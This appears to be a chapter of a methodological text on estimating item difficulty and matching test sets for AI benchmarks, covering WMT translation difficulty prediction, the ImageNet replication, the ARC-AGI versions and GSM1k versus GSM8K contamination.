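Anchors and IRT both need scores on the new items, but in translation, organisers can roughly estimate difficulty before anyone has translated the texts. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty for a particular system and language as the score people give the resulting translation, with lower scores meaning harder texts. Their estimator, sentinel-src, predicts that score without using a translation.

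The developers built it from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, by adding a small network that turns the model's representation of a text into one number. They trained it in two stages, first on texts from past WMT competitions paired with people's overall ratings of the translations, then on scores from a more detailed scheme in which annotators mark and classify each error. Both stages reduced the squared difference between the predicted and human scores. An earlier team had built the first version to find out how much of a translation's rating someone could guess from the source text alone.

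To test the estimator, Proietti and colleagues used the human ratings from WMT24, which were not used to train the sentinel-src-24 version. For each system and language, they compared the predicted and actual order of the texts using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of text pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They averaged τ over systems and languages.

| Way of predicting difficulty | Average τ |
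|---|---|
| True average rating of each text | 0.224 |
| sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Translating with four models and scoring the results by program | 0.177 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| Asking GPT-4o, given the target language | 0.080 |
| Complexity of the sentence structure | 0.080 |
| Random numbers | 0.003 |

A τ of 0.182 means that the estimator puts about 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is a poor guide to any single text. But even the true average rating of each text, used as its difficulty for every system and language, would reach only about 61% (first row), because texts that are hard for one system or language are often not hard for another, and the ratings are noisy. On the more detailed error annotations, the estimator fell further short of the limit, with a τ of 0.246 against a limit of 0.404.

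Even weak predictions of difficulty can shift an average when organisers use them to choose many texts. Proietti and colleagues picked the WMT24 texts with the highest predicted difficulty and looked up their human ratings. The texts chosen by sentinel-src-24 had clearly lower ratings than a random selection, not far from the lowest possible. Choosing by length or by a language model's difficulty estimates was hardly better than choosing at random.

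The estimator tends to rate longer texts as harder, with a correlation of 0.66 between length and predicted difficulty. It rates the headline-like English text "City get a nice easy draw at home" as hard and the single word "Washington" as among the easiest. Its predictions also matched some systems' results less well than others'. The match was among the weakest for Gemini-1.5-Pro, so a test set chosen this way might be relatively easy for that model. As Proietti and colleagues acknowledge, these differences between systems could be due to chance.

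### Why a prediction is weaker evidence than a human rating

A person who rates a translation can see whether the system failed, but the estimator can only identify texts that resemble those on which earlier systems got low ratings. If newer systems have overcome a weakness, the estimator will still score the texts that used to expose it as hard, and it can't detect new weaknesses until somebody rates new translations. Its scores also reflect the raters' habits. If annotators in past years were strict about social media posts, it will score posts as difficult.

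The estimator learns from ratings of machine output, and those ratings may be a poor guide to which texts a human translator would find hard. The same WMT24 ratings include one human translator's work in each language. The τ between that translator's scores and a system's was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 between two systems.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) shows how far predicted difficulty can differ from useful difficulty. The researchers changed texts word by word to make the estimator rate them as harder. With no other constraint, the texts turned into nonsense, which is hard to translate only because it means nothing, so the researchers added a reward for grammatical, natural text. With this reward, a program's average rating of the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Human judges also found the translations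 worse, though they found the texts somewhat less natural than simple paraphrases.

### How WMT25 picked harder texts

The WMT25 organisers, who include several of the estimator's developers, used its next version, sentinel-src-25, which was also trained on the WMT24 ratings. It predicted a score for each paragraph. The organisers averaged these scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selection and removed garbled texts, which guards against the nonsense problem. They selected texts this way only for news, speech and social media because they had too few texts of the other kinds to choose from.

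The selection process could be strict, as it was for speech. Kocmi and colleagues collected about 2,700 videos per language and cut a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the clips and kept about a third of the rest after a manual check. The final English set had 62 clips.

Human judges later found speech the hardest domain and literary texts the easiest. The organisers had not selected the literary texts for difficulty, so successful selection would produce this pattern, but they think errors in the automatic transcripts probably made speech hard. English news also differed from earlier years before the organisers applied the estimator, because they had collected only opinion pieces for their more complex style.

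Testing a sample of the discarded documents would give a clearer answer. The organisers could run a few unchanged systems on the selected and discarded texts in each domain, then have the same people rate all the outputs in one campaign. Speech clips from both groups would contain transcription errors, so a difference in ratings would show how much difficulty the selection itself had added. The estimator's predictions can't show this, because the organisers chose the selected texts for their high predicted difficulty.

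## Can organisers make two sets equally hard in advance?

Organisers can try to balance two sets in advance by splitting one pool of items at random, splitting it within bands of similar difficulty, or measuring each item's difficulty and balancing the averages. With 15 test items, all three methods leave some difference in difficulty. Matching items from two sources can also leave a difference that the measurements don't show.

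### Random splits, bands and measured difficulty

A random split can still leave one set harder by chance. If AdMIRe's 70 training items and 15 test items varied in difficulty as much as the ARC puzzles do, the average difficulty of the two sets would typically differ by about 5 points. In one random split in 20, it would differ by 10 points or more.

Splitting within bands prevents the worst draws. In the railway example, the organisers could draw three test questions from the 20 that involve a change of trains and seven from the other 40. The careful traveller, with 50% accuracy on changes and 90% on the rest, would then score 78% on the test split and 76.4% on the training split, on average. A small difference remains because a third of ten is not a whole number. With 12 test questions, the organisers could draw four and eight, and the expected scores would be equal.

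This balances only the part of difficulty that the bands capture. If the bands account for half of the variance in difficulty, the typical difference between the sets is multiplied by √0.5, falling from 5.1 points to 3.6. Organisers can reduce it further by having people attempt every item and then choosing a split in which the two sets' measured averages match. The table shows the difference that would typically remain in a pool the size of AdMIRe's if people solved 75% of the items on average.

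| How organisers choose the 15 test items | Typical difference for people | Typical difference for models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Within bands that explain half the variance for people | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Balanced on seven people's answers per item | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Balanced on 100 people's answers per item | 1.1 | 4.7 |

The last column assumes that difficulty varies as much for models as for people, and that the two difficulties have a correlation of 0.4, roughly the value in the earlier comparison of online workers and neural networks. Under that assumption, balancing a test for people does little to balance it for models. Organisers who want sets that are equally hard for systems would do better to measure difficulty with several anchor systems.

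Even a perfect match would not make one system's train-test gap much more precise. At 75% accuracy, with 70 training items and 15 test items, the gap has a standard error of 12.3 points. Removing every difference in difficulty would reduce it only to 11.2, because a system gets some items right and others wrong even when they are equally hard.

### How matching can hide a difference

Matching becomes riskier when the two sets come from different sources. Suppose a third of the original railway questions involve a change of trains, but two thirds of the questions written by a new colleague do. The average traveller gets 76.7% of the original questions right and 63.3% of the new ones. The organisers ask ten travellers to try every question, then choose a subset of the colleague's questions with the same mix of measured scores as the originals.

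Of the original questions that exactly seven of the ten travellers got right, about half are easy questions on which the travellers were unlucky, and half are hard ones on which they were lucky. The true average accuracy on these questions is 69.8%. Of the colleague's questions with the same score, only a fifth are easy, because the colleague's set had fewer easy questions to begin with. Their true average is 57.9%, about 12 points lower.

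Over all the questions, the selected set would be 2.8 points harder than the originals, or 7.9 points harder with only three travellers per question. In both cases the measured averages would match exactly, so organisers could not detect the problem by rechecking the same data.

The best-known case is the ImageNet replication. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, following the original procedure, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given category. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. For each of 1,000 categories, they chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched the distribution in the original test set.

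Every system still scored lower, typically by 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 photographs, a 95% interval extends at most 1 point either way, so chance could not explain the drop. Tuning to the old test set was also unlikely to explain it, because the ranking of the systems hardly changed and newer systems did not lose more than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores almost returned to their original level.

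Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the two sets were matched. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The candidates from Flickr were also probably worse on average than the originals, which had already passed a quality filter. A new photograph with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely than an original with the same frequency to have scored too high by chance.

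To test this, the researchers had 40 new workers judge each photograph, with photographs from both sets mixed together. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. In the first measurement, the new set had been slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. The original data supported the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 points to 14.

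They then reweighted the new photographs to match the originals on the 40 workers' judgements, which reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, and a statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. That figure depends on the model, but a second method gave 4.6, so most of the original drop seems to have come from the initial matching of the photographs.

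The five trained people in the study by Shankar and colleagues did almost equally well on both sets, which seems to contradict this. But a worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may miss a photograph that a trained person can identify after studying it. The result of matching therefore depends on which human measurement organisers use.

Engstrom and colleagues also give a formula for how much of the difference survives. Suppose the candidates' selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the originals' follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each photograph. Then:

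share of the original difference that remains = (α + β)/(n + α + β)

With ten workers and α and β both set to 2, 29% of the difference remains. Adding workers reduces this share, but it never reaches zero.

Organisers can detect such a difference by collecting answers on the matched items from new people. They can also leave some of the original answers out of the matching and use them as a check. When Engstrom and colleagues tried this on the original data, the answers used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

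### How closely did ARC-AGI-2 match its sets?

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the ARC puzzle test, whose makers tried to make three evaluation sets equally hard in advance. In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, systems' scores suggested that the public evaluation set was easier than the private one, which made scores on the two hard to compare. The new version has a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a private set for the competition.

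The organisers tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who each worked alone. They paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts. They measured each task's difficulty by the share of people who fully solved it, and grouped the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 point between the three sets.

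How much that means depends on how many people attempted each task. The number ranged from two to ten, and the study recorded 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, or about seven each. Suppose that each set has 120 tasks, that people solve 75% of them on average, and that the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 18 points, as in ARC-AGI-1. If m people attempt each task and all attempts are independent, the measured difference between two sets has this standard error:

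√(2 × (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.18²)/(120 × m))

| People per task | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | ±7.0 points |
| 7 | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | ±3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Seven people per task are therefore too few to show that two sets match to within 1 point. Two sets with identical measured averages could easily have true averages 3 points apart. Showing a 1-point match would take about 100 people per task.

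The matching was probably still worthwhile. A random split into sets of 120 would typically leave a difference of 2.3 points, and balancing on seven answers per task would reduce it to about 1.5 if all the tasks came from one source. But the organisers preferred to put newly written tasks in the private sets, and they left already public tasks public. By the formula above, about 41% of any difference between the old and new tasks would remain after matching. If the new tasks were 10 points harder, and the private set contained only new tasks and the public set only old ones, the private set would be about 4 points harder.

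The rule that two people must have solved a task also makes tasks look easier than they are. Suppose three people try a task that half of all people can solve. At least two of them succeed half the time, and in those cases the organisers keep the task and record an average accuracy of 75%. The error shrinks with more testers, so a set whose tasks had fewer testers would look easier than it was.

This matching did not cover the public training set. That set received tasks that most people solved easily, the organisers did not calibrate its difficulty, and people did not attempt all of its tasks. A system's lower score on the evaluation tasks is therefore to be expected. Like the 12-point gap that H-ARC found for people on ARC-AGI-1, the drop is not by itself evidence of memorised training tasks.

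### Did systems find the sets equally hard?

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports ARC-AGI-1 scores for the same systems on 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 semi-private ones. The first three rows are competition entries by Jeremy Berman, Ekin Akyürek's team and Ryan Greenblatt, and the rest are commercial models given a simple prompt.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference |
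|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 points |
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Six of the seven systems scored higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, and the average difference across all seven was 5 points. This fits the organisers' view that the public set was easier, although they were comparing it with the private set. The evidence is weak because all seven systems faced the same 100 semi-private tasks. If their scores were correlated at 0.6, the average difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The public tasks had also been online since 2019, so some systems may have learned from them.

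The organisers treated a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting, and only the entry by Akyürek's team exceeded that threshold. This rule is much more likely to wrongly flag a good system than a poor one. For a system with 50% accuracy on both sets, the difference has a standard error of 5.6 points, so chance alone would produce a difference of more than 10 points about 7% of the time. For a system with 10% accuracy on both sets, that would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

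For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the winners' scores on the private set, from 24.0% for the NVARC team down to 6.5% for fifth place. Scores on one set can't show whether the other sets are equally hard. Running NVARC's system on the semi-private set as well would be only a rough check, since the difference between its scores on two sets of 120 tasks would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

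### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave up on a match

The organisers later saw close matching as a weakness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that when public and private tasks are alike, developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the results. A system can then do well on unseen private tasks even if it has little ability to handle new kinds of task. As evidence, the Foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests that the model had learned from ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

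ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games, called environments, whose rules and goals players must discover. The Foundation deliberately made the 25 public environments easier than the 110 private ones and gave the private ones different mechanics, so a large drop in score from public to private is part of the design. It does not report public scores on its official leaderboard.

The Foundation tested 414 candidate environments on 486 people, who completed about nine each in a 90-minute session. It says ten people tried each environment, but the 2,893 recorded attempts average about seven per environment. The recorded attempts exclude sessions by people who made little effort, which may explain part of the difference. An environment qualified only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter with it.

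This shows that people can solve the environments, but it does little to make them equally hard. With ten testers, an environment that only one person in ten can solve would still qualify about a quarter of the time. The private environments are split into two sets of 55, one for commercial models and one for the competition. If the Foundation divided them at random and their difficulties varied as much as ARC-AGI-1's, people's scores on the two sets would typically differ by about 3 points.

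### GSM1k, a new version of a public test

GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen them in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set written by people. A lower score on GSM1k suggests memorisation only if its problems are no harder than those in GSM8K.

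The matching worked as follows:

1. Writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's.
2. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived.
3. A final audit left 1,375. The team then discarded 170 more to bring the sizes of the answers into line with GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

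The second step removed faulty problems, but also sound ones that the solver got wrong, so it may have made the set slightly easier. The step counts were only a rough guide to difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

They checked the match in three ways. In the first, 19 people saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, about 24%, people would have recognised the new problem in only one group in 20 and guessed in the rest. The problems look alike, but they could still differ in difficulty.

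The second check measured difficulty more directly. Fourteen people solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, and the team repeated the exercise with GSM1k. The averages were 4.07 and 4.36 problems, or 57 and 61 in total, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives the difference this standard error:

√((0.93² + 1.11²)/14) ≈ 0.39 problems

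The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 fewer problems on GSM1k to 1.1 more. A real difference would have to be about 1.1 problems, or 28% of the GSM8K average, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the same people took both tests and their results were correlated at 0.5, the required difference would still be about 20% of that average, and practice could also have helped them on the second test.

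The largest fall in a model's score was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, from 43.7% to 35.7%, which is 18% fewer right answers. If GSM1k had reduced the number of problems people solved by 18%, the solver test would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. For a reduction of 8%, the chance would have been about 13%, and raising it to 80% would take about 155 people per set. The comparison between people and models is inexact, because the solver test measured speed and the models' scores measure accuracy. Still, the solver test can't rule out a difference in difficulty large enough to matter.

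For the third check, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, and found little difference between the sets. The largest GPT-2 model scored only 0.9% on GSM8K, so it could hardly have scored much lower on GSM1k, where it got 0.7%. Pythia-12B, whose training data predates GSM8K's wide circulation, scored 3.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on GSM1k, and 4.9% and 3.0% with a different prompt. These scores rest on few right answers, but they do not suggest that GSM1k is easier.

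### Memorised problems or imperfect matching?

The strongest models' scores are better evidence of whether GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard than the older models' scores are. GPT-4 scored 91.1% on GSM8K and 92.3% on GSM1k. If GSM1k had lowered every model's log-odds of a correct answer by as much as it lowered Yi-6B-Chat's, GPT-4 would have scored about 88% on it. A difference in difficulty that affects all models equally therefore can't explain the largest drops in score.

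A difference in difficulty could still explain part of the drops. All 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k, by 4.3 points on average. The same shift in log-odds would lower the score of a model at 90% by only about 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. The new problems might also be harder in a way that affects mid-scoring models but not the best ones.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes this argument in general terms. A gap between scores on an old test and a matched new one is equally consistent with memorisation, imperfect matching and overfitting to the old test's style. Scores alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible. The cause matters in practice because removing test problems from the training data would fix only memorisation.

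Zhang and colleagues have some evidence of memorisation besides the scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to show larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps despite assigning the problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models assigned them high probabilities and had hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorised test problems are probably only part of the explanation.

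The choice of prompt also mattered. The standard prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. With a prompt that used other examples and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B's gap on the same test problems shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. Some of that change may be noise, but it is a reason to take the third explanation seriously.

To check the matching with little effort, Braun suggests training a program to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. If it succeeds, the sets differ in some way that the matching missed, and the features the program found most useful can help identify the difference. If it fails, the sets are at least hard to distinguish on the features it used. This is a more systematic version of the odd-one-out test and has the same limit, since a difference in difficulty may not show in the wording.

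A better solution is to create the second set at the same time as the first. Braun recommends that test makers hold back a random part of their items at release for later checks. Recht and colleagues describe the same ideal, but knew of no such held-back set for the image collections they studied. If the items are divided at random, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, and organisers can calculate its likely size. If the second set is written later, equal difficulty depends on whether someone matched the right features of the first.

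The reserve has to be large to be useful. If AdMIRe's organisers had set aside another 15 of their 100 English expressions, teams would have had 55 to train on instead of 70. At 75% accuracy, the difference between a system's scores on the two 15-item sets would still have had a standard error of almost 16 points.
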